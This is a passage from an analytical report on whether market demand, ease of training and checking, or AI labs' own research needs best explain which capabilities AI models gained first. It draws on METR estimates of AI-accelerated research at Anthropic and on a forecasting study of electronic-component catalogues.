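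In October OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This rate depends on both the agents' skill and which tasks researchers choose to give them. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Faster serving code would save OpenAI a lot of money, and a program can measure the code's speed, so neither a laboratory's needs nor ease of checking guarantees quick success.

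METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up progress itself. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the increase in speed to AI. On that estimate, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

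The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A small experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is consistent with the estimate. People tried to make a training program run faster, and those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

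Nearly all of this evidence concerns work with a clear measure of success. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Laboratories also want help designing evaluations and choosing research directions, but models are weaker at these tasks. Laboratories apply AI to research because of their own needs, but ease of checking better explains which parts of research the models learned first.

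### A market, a race or a mission

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its business plan centers on AI that improves AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals without such AI. In a November amendment, Anthropic added that it had reached its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expects from future models.

A laboratory's own need is partly a form of market demand, because customers move quickly to better models and a company that can improve its models faster expects to sell more. Economists call this derived demand. A bakery wants an oven because people want bread, and a laboratory may want an automated researcher because people will pay for the next model.

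Competition makes the need more urgent. With rivals close behind, a laboratory may have to spend more on research than it would like, rather than improve its models at whatever pace would earn the most from customers. Anthropic has urged an industry-wide pause, but Mowshowitz notes that it will not slow down alone. Competitive pressure would explain this, but so would a sincere belief that stopping alone would do no good.

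Both companies also describe a mission. In an earlier post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI sets a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says that such a system could help solve alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. It adds that people must keep control and that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily desirable. An automated researcher would serve the mission, the race and the business, so building one does not show which motive matters most. A choice that put one motive ahead of the others would show more, such as keeping a profitable research system out of use for safety reasons while rivals went ahead.

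### Whether products on sale predict the next advance

If demand steers technology, changes in what companies sell might give early warning of the next technical advance. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) tested a version of this idea on electronic components, not AI, using about 1.74 million product records from two distributors' catalogues.

The study covered 204 capabilities, such as the switching frequency of power converters. The frontier for each capability was roughly the level that only the best 1% of products reached, and a year counted as an advance if the frontier improved by at least 26%. One forecasting model used four facts about the frontier's history. Another added 20 indicators of the products on sale, including their number and the competition between manufacturers.

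The extra indicators made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years. Accuracy, measured as the chance that a model ranks a case with an advance above a case without one, fell by 0.042 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The larger model was also overconfident. When it predicted a 20–30% chance of an advance, averaging 24%, advances followed only 10.7% of the time.

Demand may still be important, even for components. The data contain no prices or quantities sold, so a part that sold ten million units counts the same as one that sold ten. Also, the frontier consists of products that companies had already decided to sell, so demand may have influenced both sides of the comparison.

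A similar study of AI would need dated records of prices, usage and requests that models failed to handle, along with a separate measure of capability. It would also have far fewer cases, since Fithian's data cover only 26 AI systems, while M'Hamdi and Jeong had 262 advances to test their forecasts on. With so few cases, a model with 20 indicators could easily fit coincidental patterns.

### The cases compared

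| Case | Demand | Ease of training | Laboratories' own needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software agents | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Office agents | Fits | Partly: easy to grade, but screens were hard to read | Weak fit, mainly through transfer |
| Data entry after software | Fits: small wage bill | Conflicts, unless poor vision caused the delay | Fits |
| Research mathematics | Conflicts: few buyers | Fits | Partly: some methods may carry over to AI research |
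| Fluent conversation | Conflicts at first, fits later refinement | Fits: abundant text, though no automatic grader | Little bearing |
| Customer service | Fits | Fits for the checkable part | Little bearing |
| Checkable AI research | Fits indirectly, through better models to sell | Fits | Fits |
| Designing useful evaluations | Little direct bearing | Fits: hard to grade | Conflicts: wanted, but still weak |
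| Business strategy | Partly: large wage bill, but managers may keep the decision | Fits: results are slow and hard to judge | Little bearing |
| Teaching and care | Fits: great need, but little spending on AI | Fits: lasting results are hard to measure | Fits: little internal use |
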